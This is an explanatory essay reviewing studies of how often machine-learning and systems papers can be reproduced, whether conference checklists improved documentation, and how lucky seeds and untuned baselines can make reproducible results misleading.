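The organisers of the reproducibility challenge deliberately gave no success rate, but a few researchers have tried to measure one by redoing the work in many papers. The best-known of these studies tested papers from 2017 or earlier, so they describe the literature before the conference programme set out to improve it.

### Finding the code and building it

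*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016) describes the failed request that led to its much larger search for code. In 2012 Collberg and Proebsting thought they could defeat a security system described in a recent conference paper, and they asked its authors for the code. Nobody replied. They tried to write the system themselves, but the paper used a variable it never defined. When they asked about such gaps, the only answer came from someone with "few recollections of the work". The authors' university later quoted them $2,263.66 to search for the relevant emails.

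Their student assistants started with 601 papers from eight conferences and five journals, published in about 2011 to 2013. The subjects were mostly operating systems, databases, security and programming languages, with little machine learning. The assistants set aside papers with no code behind the results, papers that needed special hardware, and papers whose authors they had already emailed about other work. That left 402. They looked for each paper's code online, emailed the authors if they couldn't find it, and tried to build it, which means turning the source files into a program that can run. The study's technical report, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015), gives three rates:

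- **32.3%:** the assistants got the code and built it within 30 minutes.
- **48.3%:** they built it, however long it took.
- **54.0%:** they built it, or the authors said it would build with reasonable effort.

Nobody ran the experiments, so the 48.3% doesn't measure how many results held up. Later writers have sometimes misread the figure. Coakley and colleagues, for example, describe it as a share of 601 papers that had all shared code, but it is a share of 402 papers, many of which had no shared code.

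Whether a program builds can depend on who tries to build it. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* invited volunteers to recheck an early version of that study's data. They re-examined 36 programs that the study's assistants had recorded as failing to build, and got 34 to build with only minor changes. The volunteers chose what to recheck and probably picked likely mistakes, so we can't apply that error rate to the whole study.

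### Raff's 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) used a much harder test, in which Edward Raff wrote all the code himself. He had spent years writing a machine-learning library and had kept notes on the papers he tried to implement. The study covers 255 of these papers, published between 1984 and 2017, that proposed a new algorithm. He excluded any paper whose authors' code he had seen before succeeding. Because the code was new, this was replication, although Raff calls it "independent reproducibility".

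Edward Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He accepted a 300-fold speed-up as confirming a claimed 700-fold one. If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. He reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%.

His failure to reproduce the other 93 papers isn't evidence that their results were wrong, and he rarely suspected that they were. From memory, the main obstacles were unclear notation, missing steps and hyperparameters, and equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself.

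Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten had a statistically significant relationship with success. These six are the easiest to interpret:

| Feature | Papers Raff replicated |
|---|---|
| Times he had to read the paper to implement it | Once: 45 of 45. Two or three: 70 of 78. Four or five: 33 of 57. Six or more: 14 of 75 |
| Hyperparameters | Given: 138 of 192. Not given: 21 of 55 |
| Pseudocode | None: 58 of 79. Terse list of steps: 23 of 57. Fuller outline: 67 of 102. Close to real code: 14 of 17 |
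| Emphasis | Mainly experiments: 66 of 80. Balanced: 65 of 91. Mainly theory: 31 of 84 |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103. 500 to 1,500: 50 of 88. Longer: 30 of 64 |
| Computing needed | One consumer graphics card: 24 of 29. Desktop: 135 of 213. Cluster: 0 of 10 |

The others were the topic, the number of tables per page (more was better), the number of equations per page (fewer was better) and whether the authors answered his emails.

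The number of readings was the strongest predictor of success, but it's partly circular. Someone struggling to implement a paper will reread it, so the count reflects that difficulty as well as the quality of the writing. The hyperparameter result is more useful to a conference, since authors can easily add the settings. Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that gave them and 38% of those that didn't.

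Raff replicated 68% of the papers whose authors had released code and 59% of the rest, a gap that could be chance. So papers with released code weren't clearly easier to implement without using that code. The year of publication made no significant difference either, and Raff suggests that there was no reproducibility crisis or that it had been going on for decades.

### Did it help when authors answered?

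Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He received replies about 26 and replicated 22 of those (85%). He replicated only one of the 24 papers whose authors didn't reply (4%).

It's tempting to conclude that writing to authors raises the success rate from 63.5% to 85%. Hicsonmez and colleagues present the figures this way in 2026. But the 63.5% already includes the 22 successes that followed a reply. Raff also seems to have written mostly when he was stuck, and his record on the papers he wrote about was worse than on the rest:

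| | Replicated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors emailed | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Authors not emailed | 139 of 205 | 68% |

If all 22 would have failed without a reply, his overall rate would have been 140 of 255, or 55%, so the replies raised it by at most nine percentage points.

The gap between 85% and 4% is still large, and the answers probably explain some of it, since an author can supply a missing setting in one line. But authors who reply may also be the ones who kept good records, remember the work or trust their own result. Raff adds that a reply may have motivated him to keep going. Separating these effects would require writing to a random half of the authors and comparing the two halves.

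The study also depends on one person. He attempted many of the replications for his library, and some papers described well-known algorithms for which he could consult lecture notes. He replicated 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but he says he isn't an expert in every topic and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

### How long replication takes

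Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, analyzed how long replication took instead of whether it worked, because the result could depend on when he stopped counting. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped a year earlier.

Raff studied how long replication took using survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, with replication taking the place of death. He could work out start and finish dates for 90 of his 162 successful replications. The median time was 53.5 days, but a few took years, which raised the mean to 218.8. These are calendar days, including those he spent on other things.

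The method can also use the 93 failures, by treating them as papers he hadn't replicated yet. Raff had no record of how long he had spent on them, so he gave each the mean of 218.8 days. He then fitted a standard model:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here λ is the rate at which papers get replicated at day t, among those not yet replicated, λ₀ is that rate for a baseline paper, x is a feature of the paper and β is the strength of its effect. For papers he had to read only once, exp(β) was 4.46, so at any moment he was about four and a half times as likely to finish replicating one as he was a baseline paper. For papers he read six times or more, exp(β) was 0.27.

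In a more flexible version of the model, replication times appeared to have increased since 2005, even though his success rate hadn't changed. This is weak evidence because he had to leave out the 72 successes without dates but kept all the failures, so about half the data consists of failures whose durations he guessed. He reports similar results when he used the median instead of the mean, but giving every failure the same duration can't show whether newer failures took more effort than older ones.

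Raff also finished sooner on papers with released code, although he never looked at it. He suspects that knowing the code existed made him more confident and so more persistent.

### Gundersen's 22 papers

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, took the ten most-cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they would have needed to collect new data or use hardware they couldn't get. They found both code and data for seven of the remaining 22, and only data for the other 15. They ran the original code where they had it and otherwise wrote their own, spending at most 40 hours on each paper. They didn't contact the authors.

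They counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment, and an experiment succeeded if it gave the same numbers or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every experiment they finished succeeded, and a partial success if only some did.

| | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

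Adding the first two columns gives success rates of 6 of 7 (86%) for papers with code and 5 of 15 (33%) for papers with data only. These rates are generous, because unfinished experiments don't count against a paper. One of the five full successes with code had ten experiments, of which the team completed one. One of the data-only partial successes had 68 experiments, of which about one matched and seven failed. The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers.

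The counts are also very small. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well, and Wilson's formula for it works with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successes, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96. For 6 of 7, the centre is 0.731 and the margin 0.244, so the interval runs from 49% to 97%. For 5 of 15, it runs from 15% to 58%, so the two intervals overlap. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables.

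If only full successes count, the figures are 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. Having the code probably made these papers easier to redo, but the data don't show whether the success rate with code is closer to half or to nearly all. The intervals also assume a random sample, and these were among the most-cited papers in the field. Coakley and colleagues still used the 86% and 33% to estimate a trend for the whole field, though they called the estimate highly uncertain.

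Of the ten data-only papers that failed to replicate or gave no result, seven were attempts that ran out of time under the 40-hour limit. The 33% rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often a small team can rebuild a famous paper in that time than of how often such papers are correct.

### Does the quality of the code matter?

Gundersen and colleagues also listed 20 kinds of problem they encountered and checked which were associated with failure. They couldn't reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset didn't match the version online, or any of the four whose authors hadn't said how they split the data. They succeeded with all four papers whose code left out the random seed, and all three where they couldn't tell which version of the code the authors had used. They conclude that documenting data is very important and that code quality matters little, provided authors share the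 code.

The conclusion about data is plausible, since a team with the wrong photographs can't expect the right score. The conclusion about code mostly follows from how they counted. They could only notice a missing seed in a paper whose code they had, and six of those seven papers succeeded, so nearly any fault in the code would have been associated with success. In their statistical model, an unspecified seed is even one of the best predictors that a paper can be reproduced, though leaving out the seed can't make a paper reproducible.

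They also found no link between missing hyperparameters and failure to replicate, whereas Raff found a strong one. Raff's evidence is better on this point, because he tested more than ten times as many papers and never used the authors' code, which often contains the missing settings.

### Newer counts and smaller fields

Studies in other fields have found much lower rates for papers with shared code. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined 100 packages of code and data from papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Forty ran completely and 24 ran in part, but only 14 reproduced the published results. For 17 of the packages that ran, the researchers couldn't tell whether the results matched, because the instructions were missing or the output was unclear. If all 17 had matched, the rate would have been 31%.

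In 2022, Arvan, Pina and Parde reproduced two of eight language processing papers that had open code and data, according to Gundersen and colleagues. The Wilson interval for two of eight (25%) is 7% to 59%, which overlaps with the interval for six of seven (86%). Both results are compatible with a true rate of, say, 55%.

In a study of recommender systems cited in Raff's 2020 paper, Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce seven of 18 papers with reasonable effort. That count includes six papers whose new method did worse than a better-tuned baseline.

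Some recent studies had people reuse methods or redo results, but their aim wasn't to count how many results held up. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) ran 47 sessions in which people tried to use a method from computational social science, such as sorting posts by topic. Participants succeeded most often, and fastest, when they had rewritten instructions and a ready-made software environment. The researchers had already checked that all 20 repositories worked, so the study is about how to make working code easier to use. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people made 50 attempts to redo results from 20 papers, to measure how much AI agents helped them.

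### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The studies asked different questions, so their headline rates don't show a trend over time. The rates were 48.3% for the study that appeared in 2016, 63.5% for 2019, 50% for 2024 and 14% for 2026.

| Study | What the team did | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | Looked for the code and built it | The program builds | 48.3% of 402 |
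| Raff | Wrote new code, with no time limit | 75% of the claims hold | 63.5% of 255 |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Ran the authors' code or wrote new code, for up to 40 hours | At least one experiment matches | 50% of 22 |
| *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* | Ran the authors' package | The results match | 14% of 100 |

Changing how results are counted can greatly change the rate within a single study. Gundersen and colleagues' 50% falls to 27% if only full successes count, or to 37% if the eight papers they dropped count as failures. The task affects the rate as much. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of AI agents, one agent reproduced 41% of papers when it had to run existing code, 27% when it had to retrain the model and 12% when it had to write the program itself. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) notes that studies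 in other fields also differ in how much troubleshooting they allow.

The dates on such a graph would also be misleading. Raff's study appeared three years after Collberg and Proebsting's, but the papers it covered go back to 1984. Gundersen and colleagues' 2024 study covered papers from 2012 to 2016. The closest evidence of a trend under a constant rule is Raff's comparison of the papers in his sample by year, which showed no change over time, but the sample ends in 2017, before the first checklist.

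A before-and-after comparison would need random samples of papers from both periods, with the same people following the same rule. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would require about 170 papers from each period. At 40 hours a paper, that is 13,600 hours, more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Gundersen's team could rarely finish a paper in 40 hours.

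## Whether checklists improved what papers document

Replicating enough papers to compare two periods would take years, but researchers can count what papers document across a whole field. Coakley and colleagues did this in June 2026 for all 56,800 main-conference papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS from 2014 to 2024. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so the researchers used a language model to read them. The study builds on a 2018 survey of 400 papers and a later replication study of 22, both by Odd Erik Gundersen, one of the four researchers.

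### How the model scored a paper

People had already labelled the 400 papers from the 2018 survey by hand, so the team could test the model against them. They dropped items for which nearly every paper had the same label, and items on which the model agreed too rarely with the people. Seven documentation variables remained:

| Variable | What counts as a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Open code | A link to the paper's own code, or a statement that it is in the supplement; a promise to release it later doesn't count |
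| Open datasets | A well-known public dataset, or a link or full citation for another one |
| Dataset splits | Percentages, counts or a cited standard division into training, validation and test sets |
| Pseudocode | A labelled algorithm or steps laid out like code |
| Hardware | A specific processor or graphics card; "on a GPU" is not enough |
| Software | Named packages with version numbers |
| Experiment setup | Actual hyperparameter values or training settings |

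A script sent the full text of each paper's main PDF to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single request, along with the questions and examples of wording that should or shouldn't count. The request didn't include figures or separate supplements. The model answered each question and quoted the passage that supported its answer. The team estimated that processing all the papers would cost about $222.

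The team revised the questions until the model's answers on the 400 papers stopped improving, then ran the final version five times. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 95% of papers when asked about open code and hardware, but for only 74% when asked about experiment setup.

For their hand check of 160 randomly drawn papers, the team report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of true cases it found):

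F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For software, precision was 72% and recall 93%, giving an F1 of 81%. Hardware and open datasets each scored 96%, and open code scored 93%. Dataset splits (81%) and experiment setup (86%) scored lower.

Recall was higher than precision on six of the seven variables, so the model produced more false positives than false negatives, and the reported percentages are probably somewhat high. This matters little for a trend, provided the model made the same kinds of mistakes every year.

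### What changed in a decade

| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more of the seven variables | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| None | 3% | 0.3% |
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

Open code accounts for most of the improvement. Very few papers have all seven, but not every paper needs them all. For example, a paper that compares existing models may have no new algorithm to set out in pseudocode.

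Coakley and colleagues compared papers by academics with papers that had at least one author from a company. For each variable, conference and year, they checked which group had the higher percentage. Industry papers were ahead 200 times and academic papers 177 times, with one tie. The difference could easily be chance. Academic papers were ahead more often until 2017, and industry papers have been since 2018. The team suggests that companies now publish fewer papers, and that the remaining ones are essentially academic research by people trained in universities.

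Counting all seven variables equally hides a difference between academic and industry papers. At AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, academic papers had open code more often than industry papers in every year from 2022 to 2024, so the old complaint that companies share less code still holds. In each of those years, industry papers more often described their dataset splits, which authors can do without releasing anything.

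### From documentation to an estimated success rate

Coakley and colleagues went on to estimate how many of these papers another team could reproduce. They used the success rates from Gundersen's replication study, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data only, and multiplied each by the share of papers of that kind:

2014: 11% × 0.86 + 57% × 0.33 = 28%

2024: 64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 = 64%

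It is a coincidence that the 2024 result equals the share of papers with both code and data. The estimated number of reproducible papers rose from about 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024.

The other papers, 32% in 2014 and 9% in 2024, used private data. The team says it excluded them, but it counted them as failures in its calculation. Excluding them raises the estimates to 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, so part of the original rise comes from authors switching to public data.

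The 2024 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 35% using the lower ends of the two rates' confidence intervals (49% and 15%) to about 78% using the upper ends (97% and 58%). The 2014 estimate similarly ranges from 14% to 44%. The overlap between these ranges doesn't cast doubt on the rise, because the same two rates apply to both years. Even in the least favourable combination, with the low rate for papers with code and the high rate for papers without, the estimate rises from 38% to 47%.

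A bigger weakness is assuming that the rates stayed constant for a decade. In 2014 only 13% of papers had open code, and their authors were probably more careful than most. Now that sharing is normal, authors who share code may be less careful on average, so the success rate for their papers could be well below 86%.

The estimate is also too high because the model counted links to code whether or not they worked. Hicsonmez and colleagues' count of repositories suggests that the share of papers with code is about 20 points lower. Moving 20 points from "code and data" to "data only" cuts the 2024 estimate to 53%. If partial successes in Gundersen's study don't count, the estimate rises from 12% in 2014 to 48% in 2024.

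Every version of the estimate shows a rise because each one counts shared code and data, just on a different scale. The estimate provides little evidence about whether experiments became more reliable.

Coakley and colleagues say that growth in the estimate has slowed recently and that the field may be near its practical limits, partly because some data will always be private. They see more room for improvement in the 27% of papers that used open data but had no code. If all of those papers came with code, the estimate would rise to 78% by the same arithmetic (91% × 0.86). They want conferences to expect sharing by default and to ask authors who can't share to explain why.

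### The before-and-after test

To see whether checklists had contributed to the rise, the team compared trends before and after each conference introduced its checklist or, for ICLR, its optional reproducibility statement. For each variable at each conference, they fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before the year of introduction and another to the percentages from that year on. A line's slope is the average change in percentage points per year, so the second line should be steeper if the checklist or statement sped up documentation.

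Across seven variables at five conferences, 15 of the 35 trends were steeper after the checklist was introduced. If steeper and shallower trends were equally likely, 15 or more would be steeper 84% of the time (p = 0.84). At least 23 would have been needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. Coakley and colleagues conclude that documentation was already improving and that the checklists did not systematically speed this up.

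The conferences differ a good deal, though:

| Conference | Years with the form | Variables with a steeper slope | Open code, points per year before and after | Hardware, points per year before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019–2024 | 5 of 7 | 5.0, then 4.9 | 0.8, then 11.7 |
| IJCAI | 2021–2024 | 4 of 7 | 4.8, then 5.2 | −0.3, then 1.2 |
| AAAI | 2021–2024 | 1 of 7 | 4.5, then 4.4 | 1.1, then 1.9 |
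| ICLR | 2022–2024 | 3 of 7 | 4.9, then 0.0 | 1.6, then 2.2 |
| ICML | 2023–2024 | 2 of 7 | 5.7, then 1.4 | 1.6, then 7.4 |

Hardware reporting is the only one of the seven variables that sped up at all five venues. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so by luck is about 20%, so the direction alone isn't strong evidence. The size of the change at NeurIPS is much harder to explain by luck. At 11.7 percentage points a year, the share of papers that describe their hardware would rise by nearly 60 points between 2019 and 2024.

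The other NeurIPS slopes also fit badly with the conclusion that documentation was improving anyway. Before 2019, only open code and open datasets were already growing quickly there. The other five variables, which cover details that authors have to write out, were flat or falling, with slopes between −0.9 and 0.8 points a year. All five rose after the checklist arrived, with steeper slopes than before.

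### Did the hardware really get better documented?

The 2024 NeurIPS form, which Goldberg and colleagues reprint, instructs authors to report this information, specifically the type of processor, the memory and the computing time for each experiment. It takes most authors about a minute to look up which graphics card they used, so this item is easy to fix, like the details of how scientists kept their animals in the *PLOS ONE* trial.

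However, the model may have found more hardware descriptions at NeurIPS partly because the PDFs changed. By 2024 NeurIPS was publishing the completed checklist with each paper, according to the template reprinted in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), whereas in 2021 authors could leave it out. A justification such as "we used one A100" would count as a hardware description even if the rest of the paper never mentioned hardware. NeurIPS's *FAQ* also let authors put their appendices in the same file as the final 2024 paper. If this became more common, the model would have picked up details that had previously been in a separate supplement.

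The checklist printed in a paper can also mislead the model. For one NeurIPS 2022 paper, the model treated a "Yes" on the checklist as proof that the code was available, but the human reader disagreed. For another NeurIPS paper, the checklist cited a section for the computing resources, but the model correctly answered no because that section contained no hardware details.

The team published the quotation the model used to support each answer, so other researchers could count how many of the NeurIPS hardware answers rely on the checklist or an appendix. Until someone does, it's reasonable to think the checklist prompted many authors to name their hardware, and the true increase was smaller than 11.7 points a year.

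### Why 15 out of 35 settles less than it seems

A coin-toss test assumes that the 35 comparisons are independent, but each paper contributes to all seven of its conference's variables, and a new page limit could change several of them at once. The evidence is therefore closer to five observations than to 35, and a test with so few could easily miss a real effect. The test also ignores the size of each change, so a change from −0.38 to −0.01 points a year in open datasets at ICLR counts as much as the jump in hardware at NeurIPS. Averaging the changes doesn't show a general benefit, since slopes rose by an average of 2.6 points a year at NeurIPS and fell by an average of 1.4 at the other four conferences.

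Some variables had little room left to grow. If 85% of a conference's papers already use open datasets, that share can't rise by four points a year for more than a few years, whatever the checklist asks. The use of open datasets was near this limit by 2024, and its growth slowed at NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI after they introduced checklists. A comparison of growth before and after the checklists counts these slowdowns against them, even though the limit may partly explain the slowdowns.

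The "after" periods are also short. ICML's covers only 2023 and 2024, so its second line joins just two points. One unusual year could determine the results of all seven ICML comparisons.

A more basic problem is that a checklist can improve documentation without changing the slope of the trend. Suppose 40% of a conference's papers describe their hardware every year before the checklist, and 60% do every year after it. The checklist has added 20 points, but comparing the slopes shows no improvement because both are flat. Medical researchers usually deal with this by using an interrupted time series, which estimates the jump and the change in slope separately.

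A checklist can also keep a trend going. The share of NeurIPS papers with open code grew at almost exactly the same rate before and after 2019. It might have done so anyway, or it might have levelled off at 50% without a yearly reminder and a code policy. The matching growth rates are consistent with both possibilities.

The "before" and "after" periods are also not clearly separated. Researchers submit to several of these conferences, so an author who learned to report hyperparameter ranges for NeurIPS 2019 may have done the same at ICML 2020, which the test counts as "before". NeurIPS 2018 also counts as "before", although its authors tried an early version of the checklist on their final papers. The NeurIPS "after" period covers several versions of the checklist, including the 2021 one, which asked for less experimental detail than the original.

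Finally, there is no comparison group, because all five conferences adopted some kind of form. Since the forms asked about different things, a rough substitute is to compare the variables each form asked about with those it didn't. According to the team's list of what each form covered, 26 of the 35 comparisons involve a variable that the form asked about. Slopes rose in 12 of those 26 (46%) and in 3 of the other 9 (33%). The difference is in the direction we'd expect if checklists helped, but it's far too small to rely on.

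### Comparisons with papers that had no checklist

Studies of checklists in biology have had better comparison groups. In *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research*, trained readers checked animal studies for four details, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. Before the *Nature* journals made their checklist compulsory, none of 203 papers covered all four, and afterwards 31 of 181 did. Among matched papers in other journals, 1 of 164 covered all four before the change and 1 of 189 did afterwards. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, used 80 papers to compare *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such checklist. Between 2013 and 2015, reporting of random assignment, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three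 times as much at *Nature* as at *Cell*.

In these studies, a general move towards openness would also have affected the other journals, but other editorial changes at *Nature* would not have. Machine learning researchers could take the same approach by applying Coakley and colleagues' questions to papers from conferences that adopted no checklist.

*Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) scored 168 papers from 2016 to 2025 in one track of a conference on evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection. The papers covered 62% of the relevant items on average, and differences between years were not significant (p = 0.36). Documentation evidently didn't improve at the same pace everywhere in AI, but 168 papers are too few to detect a modest rise, and the items differed from Coakley and colleagues'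 seven.

### Assigning the form at random

Most of these problems would disappear if a random half of authors received the checklist, an experiment that Pineau and Sinha suggested in 2019. The experiment would need about 1,560 papers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% on one variable. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so a single year's papers would be enough.

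Machine learning conferences have already randomised some of their own procedures. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that ICLR 2025 randomly sorted its 11,603 submissions into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews got automated feedback. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML 2026 randomly assigned one of two policies on using language models to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either.

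Many researchers submit several papers, so in a trial of the checklist, an author who got the form for one paper would remember the questions when writing another. Assigning whole groups of co-authors to the same condition would reduce this problem. Scorers should see the papers without the checklist, or they would count the completed form itself as better documentation. After seven years, most authors know the questions by heart, so a trial today would measure the effect of removing the form. Adding a new question for half the authors would be a cleaner test of what authors can learn from a form.

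In a trial at *PLOS ONE*, Hair and colleagues found that manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would only measure documentation. Momeni and colleagues point out that most studies of checklists look at the quality of reporting and don't test whether anyone can reproduce the work. The organisers could also test reproducibility by having a team try to reproduce a random sample of papers from each group, without knowing which authors had filled in the form.

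## Why a result can be reproduced and still be wrong

A replication team could reproduce every paper in its sample and some of the conclusions could still be wrong, because rerunning the code only shows whether it gives the published numbers. If the original researchers had a lucky seed, barely tuned their baseline or let test data into the training set, a rerun will give the same misleading result. The best-known studies of luck and weak baselines date from 2017 to 2021, about when conferences were introducing their checklists.

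### How often luck produces a winner

Assume that the Lisbon group's new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and that each method's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the group trains each method once, the gap between the two scores will average zero, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 points

A 0.5-point lead for the new method is then about 0.71 standard deviations above the average, and under a normal distribution a lead at least that large happens 24% of the time. So about one in four groups with a worthless idea could report an improvement of at least half a point.

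Picking the best of five runs makes this much more likely, because the best run beats the method's true mean by 0.58 points on average. If the group compares that run with a single baseline run, the new method will score higher five times in six, since each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. It will lead by at least half a point 55% of the time. If the group instead averages five runs of each method, the chance of a half-point lead drops to about 6%.

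Releasing the code and the seeds makes such a lead easier to reproduce, but it is just as much of a fluke.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, using a program that learns to make a simulated animal run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so a single split shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often.

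*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper in its review used five seeds or fewer, including the researchers' own. Some researchers ran several seeds and reported only the best few. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a program for finding the best seed.

### Why more seeds are only a partial cure

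Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the noise in five more ordinary tasks, such as classifying images and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, training each model 200 times with everything else fixed. The split of examples into training and test sets caused the most variance. The random starting weights, which researchers commonly vary when they repeat a run, generally caused less than half as much. The total noise was about as large as the improvements researchers had been publishing.

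Part of the noise in a result comes from the size of the test set. A model that is right 94% of the time will score 94% on average, but its score will have a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 photographs and 0.24 points on one of 10,000. Testing two methods on the same photographs cancels only some of the noise in their comparison.

A group that changes only the starting weights keeps the same data and the same hyperparameters in every run, so its runs tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average of k such runs as

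σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the average of a hundred runs still has 0.36. If the runs were independent, these figures would be 0.22 and 0.05. In the task where changing the starting weights helped most, a hundred runs were worth about as much as two independent ones, which is what a correlation of 0.5 implies. Error bars from a few seeds are therefore often too narrow.

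The ideal remedy is to draw new data and repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every run, but a hundred such runs took 1,070 hours. Choosing the hyperparameters once and randomising everything else took 21 hours and gave results much closer to those of the full procedure than changing only the starting weights did.

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion under different rules. Under the first two rules below, the new method has to lead by about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement.

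| Rule for calling the new method better | Worthless methods accepted | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| It leads by the typical margin in one run each | About 10% | About 75% |
| It leads by the typical margin in the average of 50 runs each | Under 5% | About 90% |
| It wins significantly more than half of 50 paired runs, and plausibly at least three quarters | About 5% | About 30% |

The single-run comparison does badly on both counts. Comparing averages over 50 runs misses even more real improvements, because the required margin stays at two standard deviations however precisely the researcher measures the gap. The third rule works best here, although "three quarters" is a convention that Bouthillier and colleagues leave the field to settle.

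It is unclear how much practice has changed since then. NeurIPS now gives authors more guidance on error bars, but Coakley and colleagues' seven documentation variables include neither error bars nor the number of runs. The 2019 figures are also self-reported, and many authors marked error bars "not applicable".

At least some papers still omit error bars. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports averages and each method's best result over three seeds. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question on error bars, explaining that single runs are common practice in this area because repeats are often too expensive. As a partial substitute, its authors checked that the same trends appeared across different model sizes and numbers of machines. This consistency is real evidence, because if two methods were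 equally good, one of them would win all of ten independent comparisons only about once in 500 tries. But comparisons that share data and hyperparameters aren't independent, so a clean sweep is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

### Baselines that nobody had tuned

Researchers may spend months improving a new method and an afternoon setting up the baseline. This unequal effort tends to favour the new method, whereas chance alone would favour either one equally often. Pineau's 2019 checklist had an item on hyperparameters, but none on whether the baseline had received as much tuning as the new method.

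Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, checked whether newer designs for language models really beat the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time. They used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for every design and held all of them to the same limits on size. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has left to choose from at each step, so lower is better. These are the scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text:

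| Design | Best score published earlier | Score after equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell, a design found by automated search (2016) | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. In parallel work, Merity and others reached a perplexity of 57.3 with a carefully tuned LSTM, so the result wasn't peculiar to one team's setup. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it well. They call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

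The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7, a difference well below the 1.0 they regard as reliable. On a second dataset the LSTM won clearly, and on a third the designs were nearly tied. The evidence is strong that the claimed gains came from tuning, but weaker that the LSTM was the best design.

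In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that learns to detect fakes. They gave seven versions the same basic network and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each on four datasets. Then they retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds. Most versions could reach similar scores, and a weaker version could beat a stronger one if it was tuned more. The ranking also depended on the dataset. One version scored best of the seven on celebrity faces and worst on handwritten digits.

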